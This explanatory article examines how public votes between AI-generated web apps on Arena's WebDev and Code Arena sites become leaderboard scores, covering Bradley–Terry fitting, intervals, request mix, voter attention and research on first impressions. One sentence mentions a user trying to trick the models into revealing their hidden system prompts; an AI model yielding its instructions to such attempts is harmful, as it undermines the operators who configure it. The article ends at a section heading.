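# Crowd Votes on Generated Web Apps as a Measure of Quality

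## How does a vote between two generated apps become a score?

Several websites use public votes to rank AI models by how well they build web apps. A visitor types a request, perhaps for a chess game or a copy of a well-known news site, and two anonymous AI models each write an app. The visitor tries both apps and votes for the better one. Each comparison, including its vote, is called a battle. A statistical model computes a score for each AI model from many thousands of these votes, and the site publishes the scores as a leaderboard.

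The best-known of these sites belong to the company Arena, which began as a research project for comparing chatbots that the group LMSYS opened in spring 2023. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a design in which users compare two anonymous models side by side, vote, and only then see the models' names. That design has changed little since. The project became a company called LMArena, which is now called Arena. It opened WebDev Arena, its first voting site for generated web apps, in December 2024 and replaced it with Code Arena in November 2025.

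A vote between two apps can be evidence of which one a person prefers after a few minutes of clicking, or of which one works. The procedure that turns votes into scores does not separate the two, so the scores are not simply a measure of quality.

### One battle

The original WebDev Arena used the simplest form of the procedure. In an example from Arena's own account of the site, a user asks for a simple chess game. The site sends two models the request and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user never sees. The prompt tells each model to act as an expert front-end engineer and designer, write in TypeScript with React (a popular library for interactive pages), style the page with the Tailwind toolkit, and put everything in one file. In *WebDev Arena*, a note from the month of the launch, the programmer Simon Willison remarked that the site was in practice a benchmark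 of React, TypeScript and Tailwind.

The models reply in a fixed format that includes the code, the extra libraries the app needs, the command that installs them and the network port the app uses. In Arena's tests, models scored between 13 and 89 points higher without this format. The site then runs each app in its own small virtual machine, which is isolated from the others and starts in about 150 milliseconds. The user sees the two live apps side by side and can click, type and play in both.

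Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that the site shows users apps with errors just like any others. If a model has used a library that does not exist or written code that does not compile, the user still judges whatever appears on the screen.

The user then votes that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The models' names appear after the vote, and from the beginning LMSYS used only votes cast while the names were hidden.

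In WebDev Arena's early period, about 26% of votes were either ordinary ties or "both bad", compared with 35% on Chatbot Arena. Arena concluded that people find it easier to tell two apps apart than two chatbot answers. "Both bad" made up 18% of all votes, which leaves roughly 8% for ordinary ties and 74% for votes that picked a winner. Arena traced many of the "both bad" votes to missing libraries, compilation errors and faulty handling of the app's internal state.

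### From WebDev Arena to Code Arena

WebDev Arena had each model write one file in a single response. By late 2025, this no longer matched how people used coding models, which had begun to work as agents that plan a task, act, check the result and act again. Code Arena took over the leaderboard on 12 November 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

In the new system, a model can create, read and edit files and run commands, and it may take many steps before it presents an app. Arena logs every action and keeps versions of the files, so anyone with the link can reopen a finished build. Users can also keep talking to the models and ask for changes. According to a help page that Arena updated in July 2026, the voting buttons appear only after the user has opened the preview of both apps, but the user doesn't have to test a button or finish a game before voting.

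Arena started the Code Arena leaderboard from zero, without merging votes from WebDev Arena, because those votes came from a different environment with a different scoring system. The older leaderboard stayed online for a while as a historical record. Scores from the two leaderboards are therefore on separate scales, even for the same model.

The launch post also names what voters should look at. Arena lists three criteria:

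- functionality, or whether the app does what it should
- usability, or whether it is clear and responsive
- fidelity, or whether it matches the design or behaviour that the user asked for

Elsewhere, the same post adds design, taste and aesthetics to the list. Arena describes scoring each model on the three axes, but the leaderboard gives each model one overall score, with no column for functionality alone. Each voter decides how much weight to give a broken feature relative to an attractive layout.

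InfoQ's *Code Arena Launches as a New Benchmark for Real-World AI Coding Performance* (2025) reports that the platform also promised to publish confidence intervals and measure inter-rater reliability, which is how much different people agree about the same pair of apps. The leaderboard shows the intervals, but its snapshots from January and September 2026 include no reliability figure.

Early users of the site mostly got single HTML pages, but Arena reports that users now ask for multi-file React applications, dashboards, browser games and simulations. In February 2026 Arena split the rankings into an HTML board and a React board. In July it added a board for full-stack apps, which include a database and a server side, and on 24 November it announced another for 3D work. A model's "Code Arena score" still usually means its score on the main WebDev board.

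### The formula behind the score

Votes come in pairs of models, and a leaderboard needs a single list. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons. It gives every competitor one strength, and the difference between two strengths determines how likely each side is to win. Arena prints the strengths on a scale like the Elo scale from chess, and the result is a model's Arena score. On this scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

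P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

If the two scores are equal, the exponent is zero, 10^0 is 1, and the probability comes out at one half.

Gaps that look large in a ranking often amount to a few extra wins per hundred battles. On LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* of 9 January 2026, the first model had 1511 points and the second 1481, a gap of 30. The exponent is −30/400, or −0.075, and ten to that power is 0.841. The leader should therefore win 1/(1 + 0.841), or about 54%, of its battles against the runner-up. The sixth model had 1444 points and the fifteenth 1367, and that gap of 77 gives 1/(1 + 0.642), or about 61%. The first model was 410 points ahead of the last of the 34, which gives 91%.

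To find the scores, the software takes all the recorded battles and searches for the set of scores that would have made their outcomes most probable. In the plain version of the method, the total number of wins the formula predicts for each model against the opponents it met equals its actual number of wins. This is how the fit accounts for the strength of the opposition, so a model that wins half its battles against high-scoring models ends up far above one that wins half its battles against low-scoring models.

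The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every score would not change any prediction. If all models improved by the same amount, their scores would stay the same. No particular Arena score therefore shows that a model's apps are good, or that they work.

Chatbot Arena began with Elo ratings, which are updated after every game. This suits chess players, whose strength changes over time. Arena points out that a given AI model stays the same, so all its battles can count together. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that a score updated after each game adapts when conditions change but never settles, while a score fitted to all the data at once converges on the true strength, provided there is one. Arena's *FAQ* adds a practical reason for using Bradley–Terry: it is easy to extend with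 other features of a response, which Arena uses to adjust some of its leaderboards for style.

The forum thread *Human level representation?* quotes older Elo code from Chatbot Arena that counts both a tie and a vote of "both bad" as half a win for each side. Either result pulls the two scores towards each other, which benefits the weaker model. Arena also counted ties as half wins when it computed win rates for WebDev Arena. When "both bad" counts as a tie, a battle between two apps that crashed affects the scores in the same way as a battle between two excellent ones, so the scores lose the voters' clearest complaint about apps that do not work.

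Arena excludes some votes before it calculates scores. According to its changelog, in September 2025 it added a filter for users whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. In January 2026 it began applying its other filters more consistently, including one for battles that reveal a model's identity. Arena reported that the January change barely altered the rankings.

### Intervals and ranges of places

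A score from a finite number of votes is an estimate, so Arena shows a margin beside it. The margin marks a 95% confidence interval. If the votes were collected many times under the same conditions, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true strength. LMArena published the code as an open-source package, Arena-Rank, which computes the intervals from a formula. Older code instead refitted the statistical model to many random resamplings of the votes. Arena-Rank also reweights the data to treat models with few battles fairly.

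The top of the January 2026 board looked like this.

| Place | Developer | Score | 95% interval | Votes | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | 1511 | 1501–1521 | 5,730 | 1 |
| 2 | OpenAI | 1481 | 1464–1498 | 1,647 | 2–5 |
| 3 | Anthropic | 1479 | 1469–1489 | 5,445 | 2–4 |
| 4 | Google | 1468 | 1460–1476 | 11,612 | 2–5 |
| 5 | Google | 1455 | 1445–1465 | 4,997 | 3–6 |
| 6 | Z.ai | 1444 | 1433–1455 | 3,651 | 5–7 |

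The last column, which Arena calls the rank spread, shows the best and worst place a model could have, given the intervals of all the models. The OpenAI model in second place has an interval of 1464 to 1498. It cannot be first, because the leader's interval starts at 1501. It could be as low as fifth, because the intervals of the next three models all reach above 1464, the fifth model's by a single point. The model in third place has a narrower range than the one in second because it has more than three times as many votes. The ranges are wider further down. The models in eighth to twelfth place all have a range of 8 to 14, so their order on the board means very little.

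The width of the margin depends mostly on the number of battles. A battle between two equally strong models carries statistical information of ¼ × (ln 10/400)². If the opponents' strengths are treated as known, n such battles give a standard error of about 347/√n points and a 95% margin of about 680/√n. This rule of thumb gives 17 points for 1,647 battles, which matches the board, and 9 points for 5,730 battles, where the board shows 10. Halving a margin takes four times as many battles. Two models 10 points apart, where the stronger has a predicted win rate of 51.4%, would need around 18,500 battles each before their intervals stopped overlapping.

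These margins cover only the random error from sampling votes. If users tend to overlook a certain kind of fault, more votes will narrow the interval without correcting the score for that fault.

### The leaderboard today

By 19 June 2026, the WebDev board had grown to 391,241 votes on 90 models, and Arena gave Anthropic's claude-fable-5 a score of 1654. In a snapshot from 9 September 2026, Arena ranked 127 models. Its table counts each battle twice, once for each model, so the total of about 960,000 votes represents roughly 480,000 battles.

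An OpenAI model led with 1796 points, plus or minus 19, ahead of an Anthropic model with 1764, plus or minus 15. They were almost certainly gpt-6-astra-max and claude-fable-5.1-max, which the Arena changelog lists as added on 5 and 2 September, respectively. The 32-point gap predicts a win rate of about 55% for the leader. The two intervals overlapped by two points, so either model could place first or second. Both had few votes so far, 1,810 and 2,570 respectively. The third model was well behind, with 1688 points.

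This ranking may well be out of date, because Arena added claude-opus-5.5-max, gpt-6.1-sol-max and gemini-4-argon-high to the leaderboard in late September and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

The other large voting site, Design Arena, also draws voters from around the world. Like Code Arena, it collects blind votes on pairs and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them, with a starting value of 1,200 points. In *Web design*, a French compilation of the site's rankings, Rozier counted 369,458 votes as of 20 November 2026 on the combined board for models that work as agents. Claude Opus 5.5 led that board with 1,442 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 1,395. These scores are not directly comparable with Code Arena's because the starting value, the opponents and the requests all differ.

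Models with very different win rates can have nearly the same score. A little lower on Design Arena's board, Claude Fable 5.2 had won 68.8% of its battles and GPT-6.1 Sol 50.0%, yet their scores were 1363 and 1360. This is probably because GPT-6.1 Sol had faced much stronger opponents, and the fit adjusted its score for that.

### What people use the votes for

Ranking models is the first use and the most visible one. Developers consult the boards when they choose a model.

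The second use is to check automated graders, which are programs that score or compare apps without a person. Human votes are slow to gather, and a company that wants to compare hundreds of versions of a model cannot wait for thousands of visitors to try each one. One kind of grader is the LLM judge, a language model prompted to score an app or choose between two. The judge often works with a rubric, a written list of criteria. For a chess game, the rubric might include whether the board highlights legal moves and whether the program recognises checkmate. Researchers test a grader's reliability by comparing its choices with human votes in one of two ways. Pair-level agreement is the share of individual battles in which the grader picks the same winner as the human. Ranking agreement is how closely the grader's order of models matches the leaderboard. A grader can have high ranking agreement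 and low pair-level agreement, because errors on single battles may cancel out over thousands of them.

The third use of the votes is to train a reward model, which learns from human choices to score an app or any other response. Developers can then use those scores to train other models. Reward models usually use Bradley–Terry too, but they apply it to individual responses, while the leaderboard fits one strength for each AI model. The reward model learns to assign each response a number, so that the difference between two numbers predicts which response a person would choose. Arena's *How It Works* tells users that the company shares some of their feedback with model developers to help build better models.

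Arena uses its own reward model to estimate scores for new models before people have voted on them. It introduced this system, AutoEval, on 30 July 2026 and uses it on Code Arena as well as its other boards. According to Arena, the new model answers real requests taken from live battles. For each request, the reward model scores the new answer and one from the battle, then converts the difference into a probability, which serves as a vote. Arena applies its usual ranking method to these artificial votes together with the human votes on other models. The new model's score is labeled "AutoEval" until enough people have voted on it.

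## What do people ask for, and who is voting?

An Arena score is an average over whatever visitors happen to request. Models differ in what they do well, so a different mix of requests could produce a different ranking. For example, Arena found in WebDev Arena's early data that Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked among the lowest models on games but did much better on other kinds of app. The mix depends on who visits the site and what the start page suggests to them.

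### Short requests and sample prompts

Arena used topic-modelling software to sort the early requests into 11 broad categories. The largest were website design (15.3%), games (12.1%) and clones of existing sites (11.6%). The other eight made up the remaining 61%.

Most requests were very short. The median was 11 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and three quarters had 29 or fewer. The mean was 155 because a few users pasted in very long texts, the longest about 269,000 tokens.

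Many visitors wrote nothing of their own. The start page displayed sample prompts, and a large share of the votes came from battles that used one. Arena listed the five most common requests:

| Request | Times |
|---|---|
| Clone of the code editors VS Code or Cursor | 4,189 |
| Clone of WhatsApp | 3,385 |
| Game of chess | 3,154 |
| Clone of Hacker News | 2,740 |
| Modern Twitter profile layout | 2,544 |

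These five account for 16,012 of the 103,096 votes Arena had at the time, or about 16%. Four of the five are requests to imitate a well-known product.

Arena then removed the duplicates, which left 61,473 votes, and recomputed the leaderboard. The order hardly changed. The top three models kept their places, and the largest move was by an early version of Grok 3, which fell from fourth to seventh. This drop means little, because the models in fourth to seventh place were now within nine points of each other.

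The gap between the first model's score and the last's shrank from 551 points to 512. Arena attributes the changes in score mainly to the smaller number of votes, but fewer votes should mostly add random scatter. The gap may also have shrunk because the repeated prompts separated strong models from weak ones slightly more sharply than other requests did.

So the sample prompts probably did not distort the early ranking much. This check cannot show whether the ranking would hold for long, detailed specifications, because such requests were rare before and after Arena removed the duplicates.

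Researchers who reuse the votes often discard many more of them. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) started from a public set of 10,501 WebDev Arena battles. They removed very short and repeated requests, then used a language model to reject those that were unsafe, unclear or infeasible. They also dropped battles in which an app failed to deploy or showed a blank page. This left 1,713 battles, or 16%. Some of the losses were due to duplicates and broken apps, so 16% is not the share of requests that were clear. Still, graders tested on this benchmark face a much tidier set of battles than the site's visitors produced.

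### Requests on Code Arena

In May 2026 Arena published an analysis of more than 250,000 Code Arena prompts from five months of use. Arena sorted the prompts into seven categories, and one prompt can belong to several. The most common category was reference-based design, with about 29% of prompts. Here users ask for something modelled on a known product or interface, such as a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows and a working start menu. Simulations made up about 15.3%. One user wanted to plot a function next to its first and second derivatives and drag a point along the curves.

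Over those five months, marketing sites, data tools and consumer apps took a growing share of the prompts, while games and simulations declined. A model's overall score can therefore change when visitors ask for different things, even if the model and its opponents stay the same. Arena's category boards partly deal with this by applying the usual method to one kind of request at a time.

The most detailed public description of Code Arena battles comes from Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, most of whom work at Arena. They selected 6,858 battles from July 2026 and gave each one a single category:

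| Category | Typical request | Battles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Browser game with rules and scoring | 1,288 | 18.8% |
| Brand sites | Landing page, portfolio, company site | 1,246 | 18.2% |
| Content-creation tools | Logo maker, drawing tool, diagram editor | 1,020 | 14.9% |
| Data applications | Dashboard, tracker, admin panel | 949 | 13.8% |
| Simulations | Physics demo, financial calculator | 904 | 13.2% |
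| Reference-based designs | Copy of a known interface | 753 | 11.0% |
| Consumer applications | Shop, chat app, booking site | 698 | 10.2% |

Reference-based design makes up only 11% of requests here, compared with 29% in Arena's analysis from May. The drop may reflect a change in counting rather than less interest in copies, because a request for a dashboard that looks like a known product counted in two categories in May but counts in only one here.

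The prompts in this dataset are much longer than those on WebDev Arena. The median is 68 words, but the mean is 408, again because of a few very long prompts. The apps are larger too, with a median of 14 files and 1,540 lines of code.

Chi and colleagues found that the median user voted 188 seconds after the model's final message. That time covers both apps and anything else the user looked at, so it leaves at most about a minute and a half per app, which is enough to try the main buttons but not to read the code.

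These 188 seconds do not describe all Code Arena voters, because Chi and colleagues kept a battle only if it met several conditions:

- The user picked a winner, so there are no ties.
- Both apps used the site's React template and built successfully.
- The code of the two apps differed by at least 5% of its characters.
- The user spent between 60 seconds and 10 minutes with the apps.
- The user's country was known and was not in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein.

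The time limits affect the median because they exclude anyone who voted after only 20 seconds or played a game for 15 minutes. The median for all voters could be lower or higher than 188 seconds, depending on which group is larger. The filters are reasonable for a dataset meant for testing and training graders, but they select more attentive voters and more functional apps, so the dataset's statistics probably give too favourable a picture of an ordinary battle.

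### What a vague request leaves open

The Chinese technology company Tencent runs an internal copy of Code Arena. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) labelled 369 requests from it by clarity, using labels that a language model proposed and people corrected. Of these requests, 135 were labelled clear, 134 intermediate and 100 vague, so 63.4% were not fully specified. In addition, 60.2% were classed as colloquial and 22% as technical. The median length was 105 characters. Annotators had already discarded requests they could not understand, so the original traffic was presumably vaguer.

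*WebCoderBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,572 real requests from an industrial partner. Liu and colleagues followed its labelling method, so the two sets are roughly comparable. A smaller share of the requests in *WebCoderBench*, 51%, were not fully specified. The difference is much larger for the vaguest requests, which make up 5% of *WebCoderBench* and 27% of the Tencent sample. People on a voting site may be less careful about what they type than people who are trying to get something built. This is only weak evidence, though, because the two samples also come from different companies and went through different filters.

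Even a fairly clear request leaves some of an app's behavior open. In *WebCoderBench*, one user asks for a Pomodoro timer, which divides work into timed sessions, with a minimalist design and a sound at the end. The request doesn't specify whether a break should start automatically or what should happen if the user reloads the page halfway through a session. Suppose one app restores the session after a reload and the other starts again from the beginning. Voters can notice this difference only if they reload the page, and those who do may consider the restart either a bug or natural, with nothing in the request to settle which view is right.

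The request leaves so much undefined that voters have to rely on their own taste. Both timers count down and look minimalist, so the choice may depend on the typeface or the colour of the start button. Even the sound the user specified may not affect the vote, because a standard Pomodoro session lasts 25 minutes. Unless the app allows a shorter one, someone who votes after three minutes won't hear it.

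A written checklist does not remove this problem. Liu and colleagues had three language models draft acceptance criteria for each request and asked human experts to validate them, without adding anything the user had not requested. The lists average 13.8 criteria, but the shortest has only two, and two apps that meet both can still differ in almost every way a user would care about.

Vague requests can still test a useful ability, because real customers also leave things out and a model has to guess what they wanted. A voter who wrote the request also knows what they had in mind, which an outside annotator can only infer. That advantage largely disappears with sample prompts, because the voter did not write the request and may have no use for, say, a WhatsApp clone. But a request to copy a known site is more specific than its length suggests, since anyone who knows Hacker News can compare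 the visible parts of the copy with the original.

### The voters

Little is known about who votes. When Arena launched Code Arena, it said the site was for developers, model builders, prototypers, knowledge workers and creative professionals. Its July 2026 announcement of the full-stack version added entrepreneurs, small businesses and AI labs. Both lists describe the intended audience, and neither includes figures. A professional web developer and a curious teenager each cast one vote, and the published scores do not show how many of each there are.

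Skill matters because experienced programmers and other voters would probably notice different things. Code Arena lets users open an app's source code, and also the database if the app is full-stack, so an experienced programmer could check how the app stores its data. But users can vote without opening either, and a vote counts the same whether the voter read the code or looked only at the page.

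Users' motives are just as unclear, and their requests give only hints. When Willison tried WebDev Arena, he asked for a tool that extracts headings from a web page. He had built that tool with another service a few days earlier, so he was testing the site and did not need the app. He then tried to trick the models into displaying their hidden instructions. In a request that Arena published in May 2026, by contrast, a user asked for a Chrome extension that restyles Google Drive, packaged for upload to the extension store. That user apparently meant to publish the result.

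Someone who plans to use an app every day has a reason to check that it saves their work, while someone comparing models for fun can vote on a first impression. For most votes, it is impossible to tell which kind of user cast them. Users can now publish full-stack apps directly to Vercel, a hosting company. Publishing an app would be better evidence that the user wanted it, but their vote counts the same either way.

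Some voters are also careless. Arena's filter for abnormal voting patterns addresses the worst cases. Liu and colleagues at Tencent had six annotators review 200 votes from the internal site and correct those that looked irresponsible before comparing the votes with their automated scores. This suggests that limiting a voting site to one company does not guarantee careful votes.

### What the sites leave out

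WebDev Arena was a narrow test of programming because every app was a single-file React app built on the Next.js framework. Arena acknowledged that this format excluded other popular front-end frameworks, such as Vue and Svelte, and server software such as Django and Rails. It also acknowledged that real projects usually have many files. The restriction even overrode users' requests, as when Willison began his with "No React" and both models built React apps anyway.

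Much of this changed once Code Arena supported multi-file React projects. In April 2026 Arena also opened a leaderboard for apps that models build from an image. It added full-stack apps on 2 July, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). Models can now set up a PostgreSQL database, add user accounts, connect to outside services such as a payment system, run any command in the terminal and search the web for documentation.

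According to Arena, these features appear only when the request calls for them, for example by mentioning a database or a login. Someone who asks for "a recipe site" will normally get a front end without permanent storage. The July dataset does not cover the newer kind of app, because Chi and colleagues included only battles that used the React template.

Even when an app has a back end, people who vote after a few minutes can't test much of what it is for. Arena gives the example of a learning app that saves users' progress as they return over days or weeks. A voter would have to come back the next day to be sure that it does. Maintainability takes even longer to judge. Users can ask for changes before they vote, which gives some idea of how easily the model can revise its own work, but no voter sees what happens when another programmer has to extend the code a year later.

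Security is harder to judge by clicking than either of these. Full-stack apps on Code Arena can use row-level security, database rules that determine which records each user may read. Suppose two models each build an online shop, and one gets these rules wrong, so that any customer can read everyone else's orders. A voter who creates one account and buys one pair of shoes in each shop will think both work equally well.

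## How much of a vote is settled by the first screen and its styling?

Voters see an app's opening screen before they press a button, but they can't see its database rules or how it will behave next week. If that first screen settled most votes, Arena scores would largely measure visual design, and the minutes voters spend clicking would change few votes.

The most direct evidence comes from an appendix in which Chi and colleagues trained reward models to predict votes from recordings of the apps, varying how much of each recording the models received. They did not track what voters looked at or question them.

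### Predicting votes from a recording

The test covered 3,327 battles between games, which Chi and colleagues collected separately from their main dataset. An AI agent based on GPT 5.4 Mini played each game while software saved up to 26 frames of the screen. The reward model, built on the open model Qwen3.5-9B, received the frames and short notes on the agent's actions and reasoning, but no source code. Chi and colleagues then measured how often the reward model scored the voter's choice higher, which random guessing would do half the time.

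Chi and colleagues trained separate reward models for each length of recording. They repeated the training ten times with different random seeds and averaged the results. The table also includes their tests of image resolution and source code on the same 3,327 battles.

| What the reward model received | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| Opening frame | 64.37% |
| First 4 frames | 67.84% |
| All 26 frames | 69.29% |
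| All 26 frames, lowest resolution | 68.25% |
| One screenshot, depending on resolution | 64.85–65.27% |
| Source code only | 68.62% |
| Source code and a screenshot | 69.30% |
| Source code and frames, without the agent's notes | 70.21% |

With only the opening frame, the reward model matched 64.37% of the votes, 14.37 points better than guessing. With all 26 frames, it was 19.29 points better than guessing. The opening frame alone therefore gave about three quarters of that improvement, and four frames gave 92%.

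With only the first screen, the reward model was right 64.37% of the time. A grader would do as well by always picking the winner in 29% of the battles and tossing a coin for the rest. The equivalent figure for the full recording is 39%. These results therefore do not show that the first screen settles three quarters of votes. The reward model failed to capture most of what decides a vote. The recording may not have shown it, the model may have failed to use it, or voters may differ in taste and make mistakes.

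The figure of three quarters also depends on the measure used. If predictions are scored in bits, by how much they reduce uncertainty, the last few points of accuracy count for more. The first frame supplied about 0.06 bits per vote and the full recording about 0.11, so the first frame's share falls to 55%. The share is also lower when compared with a better grader. The best accuracy on these battles was 71.43%, from a reward model three times the size that had both code and recordings. Measured against that accuracy, the first frame's share is 67%.

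The full recording is also very short. At the nominal rate of five frames per second, 26 frames cover five seconds of play and four frames cover 0.6 seconds. People who vote after a few minutes have seen far more of each game, perhaps including a second level or a score that fails to update. The experiment compares the first instant with the first few seconds, and does not test how much a reward model could learn from three minutes of competent play.

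The early frames probably add so much because many games open with a title screen. Chi and colleagues instruct agents that play games to press the relevant key if they see a title screen. The first frame of such a game shows the artwork and the start button, while the next few can show whether the game starts and how it moves.

### Sharper pictures

Chi and colleagues tested whether sharper screenshots predict votes better, as they should if voters react mainly to fine visual detail. They varied the number of visual tokens, the units into which the reward model divides an image. For screenshots, agreement with the votes stayed at about 65% at every resolution they tried. For recordings, raising the limit from 128 to 960 tokens for every two frames increased agreement from 68.25% to 69.29%.

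Even the coarsest recording was about three points better than the best screenshot, so seeing several moments of a game mattered more than seeing one moment clearly. The longer recordings also came with more of the agent's notes, but these probably do not explain the gain, because adding the notes in a separate test with source code changed agreement by only 0.03 points in either direction.

The screenshot result suggests that the useful information in a still image is coarse, such as the layout and the main colours. However, the researchers kept the image-processing part of the reward model fixed during training, so the sharper images may have contained details that matter to voters but that the model never learned to use.

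In a similar test on people, Thielsch and Hirschfeld (2012) showed 92 participants websites in a blurred version, a version that kept only fine detail, and the normal version, for between 50 milliseconds and 10 seconds. Participants' ratings of both altered versions correlated highly with their ratings of the normal pages. But in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, blurred pages did not predict how usable people would find the originals, while pages reduced to fine detail did. A rough impression may therefore be enough to judge a page's beauty but not whether it looks easy to use.

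### Why prediction is not influence

The source code result is the best reason not to read the three-quarters figure as a measure of influence. A reward model that saw only code agreed with 68.62% of votes. That is 18.62 points above guessing, or 97% of the full recording's gain over guessing. Yet hardly any voter decides by reading code. Since code provides 97% of the predictable signal and the opening frame provides 75%, the two must overlap heavily, and neither percentage can be the share of the vote that its source caused.

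A reward model can infer much of a game's appearance from its code, which specifies the colours, typefaces and animations as well as the rules. Adding a screenshot to the code raised agreement by only 0.7 points.

Attractive title screens and working games also tend to occur together, because a strong AI model is likely to produce both, while a weak one may fail at both. Even if every voter ignored the title screen and judged only the play, the screen would still predict votes, because it would give some indication of the model's ability. It could even reveal which model made the game, if that model has a recognisable style.

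Some evidence suggests that what happens after the first screen also affects votes. In an exploratory test on games from the main dataset, Chi and colleagues used a reward model they had trained on recordings of random key presses and clicks. Its agreement with votes rose from 70.81% to 73.23% when they gave it recordings of an agent that reacted to what was on the screen. The games and their opening screens were the same, so the extra accuracy came from what the agent's play revealed.

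All these battles were between games, and other apps may differ. A company's landing page, for example, shows much of what the user asked for as soon as it loads. In the main dataset, the advantage of recordings over code and a screenshot was largest for simulations (2.81 points on average) and games (1.74 points). This suggests that the first screen is at least as informative for most other categories as it is for games. Chi and colleagues did not repeat the recording-length test on those categories, so how much of a vote the first screen settles there is unknown.

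### First impressions in the laboratory

Experiments on human perception make it plausible that the first screen does influence voters. The best-known are by Lindgaard and colleagues (2006), who briefly showed people screenshots of web pages and asked how appealing they were. Tuch, Presslaber and colleagues (2012), in *The role of visual complexity and prototypicality regarding first impression of websites*, summarise the three studies:

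- 22 people rated 100 pages twice, each time after seeing them for 500 milliseconds. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match.
- 31 people rated 50 pages after 500 milliseconds and later with no time limit. The correlation was 0.98.
- 40 people rated 50 pages in a comparison of 50 and 500 milliseconds. The correlation was 0.97.

The pages that looked appealing in fifty milliseconds, which is too short to read a headline, were nearly always the ones that looked appealing later.

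Such high correlations can hide a lot of inconsistency, because averaging over many people cancels out their individual changes of mind. Albert and colleagues (2009) asked 64 people twice how much they trusted websites they had seen for 50 milliseconds. The average ratings from the two rounds were significantly correlated, but only about half the participants were consistent. An Arena score also averages over many voters, so a stable first impression could affect it even if many of them would answer differently on another day.

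These experiments also differ from a battle in what the participants knew. Van Schaik and Ling (2009) tested 125 people, who preferred the more attractive pages after a brief look only when given no context. Voters on Code Arena usually have plenty of context because they wrote the request. Someone who asked for a mortgage calculator may look for the interest-rate field before noticing the colour scheme.

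### Do attractive apps seem easier to use?

A first impression would matter most if it also changed how voters judge an app's function. A voter might forgive or not notice a confusing menu in a beautiful app. Researchers have studied this possibility since 1995, when Kurosu and Kashimura, two designers at Hitachi, asked more than 150 students to rate 26 layouts for a cash machine. *Changing only the aesthetic features of a domestic product* (Monk and Lelos, 2007) reports a correlation of 0.6 between the layouts' average ratings for beauty and usability.

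Kurosu and Kashimura also compared the students' usability ratings with features that interface designers believe make a machine easier to use. The ratings were less closely related to these features than to beauty. In a passage quoted in Konigi's *apparent usability vs inherent usability*, Kurosu and Kashimura suggest that appearance may strongly affect people even when they are trying to judge function.

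The students had only seen drawings, though, and could not press a button or withdraw money, so they had little except appearance to go on. Lindgaard and colleagues (2011) gave people even less to go on in *An exploration of relations between visual appeal, trustworthiness and perceived usability*. In one of their experiments, 48 people saw pages for 50 milliseconds and rated them for appeal, trustworthiness and usability. Appeal largely determined all three ratings, as one would expect when nobody had time to find out how a page worked.

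Experiments in which people use the product resemble a head-to-head vote more closely, but their results conflict. Tractinsky and colleagues (2000) varied appearance and usability separately and asked for ratings before and after use. According to a summary on the blog Chuniversiteit, participants' usability ratings after use depended on how the system looked, not on how usable it was.

*Is beautiful really usable?* (Tuch, Roth and colleagues, 2012) found the reverse. The usability of an online shop affected how beautiful participants thought it was after they had used it, but its beauty did not affect how usable they thought it was. The study used four versions of the shop, combining high or low beauty with high or low usability, and each of the 80 participants used one version to find specific items. *Is beautiful usable?* (Bargas-Avila, 2012) adds that the shop sold clothes and that participants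 had to buy the items. Participants rated the shop before and after using it, with four established questionnaires.

Other experiments suggest that using a system weakens the effect of its looks. Lee and Koubek (2010) found that people's preferences depended on appearance and only marginally on usability before use, but on both after use. Katz (2010) found that ratings of a search engine's looks and usability were correlated before people used it, but not afterwards.

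The size of the effect is just as unsettled. In *The Inference of Perceived Usability From Beauty*, Hassenzahl and Monk (2010) reviewed 25 correlations between beauty and perceived usability from 15 papers. The correlations varied widely, and Hassenzahl and Monk suspected that inconsistent methods, such as the unsystematic choice of products, were the reason. In *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability*, Grishin and Gillan (2019) note that few experimenters have varied beauty and usability separately, so the causal link is not firmly established.

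The experiments with real use are the relevant ones for votes on generated apps, since Code Arena users open both previews before voting and most probably try a few buttons. The size of the difference in usability may explain the disagreement. If both apps in a battle are easy to use, voters may well choose the better-looking one. If a checkout button in one of them does nothing, frustration may lower their opinion of the whole app, including its design. The shop experiment is consistent with this explanation, but its participants did not choose between two shops. Seeing two apps next to each other makes visual differences much easier to notice, which could give looks more weight in a battle than in the laboratory.

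### Colour, animation and other traits

If developers knew which visible traits win votes, they could tell whether a model scores well because it chooses good typefaces or because it fills the page with moving gradients. Neither Arena's posts about Code Arena nor Chi and colleagues' paper measures the effect of animation, colour, page length or the number of features on votes. In its post on the seven categories, Arena mentions a breakdown by visual quality only as a possible future step.

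Some hints come from laboratory research in which Tuch and Presslaber's team showed people 119 screenshots of real websites for between 50 and 1,000 milliseconds. The websites varied in visual complexity and in prototypicality, which is how typical a page looks for its kind. Participants preferred simple pages that looked typical. In a second study, both traits affected ratings after 17 milliseconds. Complexity had the stronger effect at first, but prototypicality became equally important with more time.

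If this carries over to battles, models that produce clean, conventional pages should do well, but it is unclear whether it does. The participants were rating single pages and had no reason to be impressed by technical skill, while some Arena voters come to see what the models can do. An elaborate animation might put off visitors to a real shop but still win a battle.

In *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) describe winning designs from a related setting. They collected 4,075 votes from designers, web developers and other professionals on sites built by ten commercial AI tools. Voters had to view each whole page in fullscreen mode before voting, so that they would not judge it by its top section alone.

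Jung and colleagues thought the most successful tools stood out for distinctive typography, coherent colours, better images and subtle animations. The less successful ones often used generic blue buttons and repetitive grids of cards. The researchers formed these impressions after looking at the results and did not measure the effect of any single trait. They also noticed that the successful tools produced more working controls and fewer broken states, so even in a benchmark of visual design, the tools with better styling also tended to produce apps that worked better.

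### How Arena adjusts text scores for style

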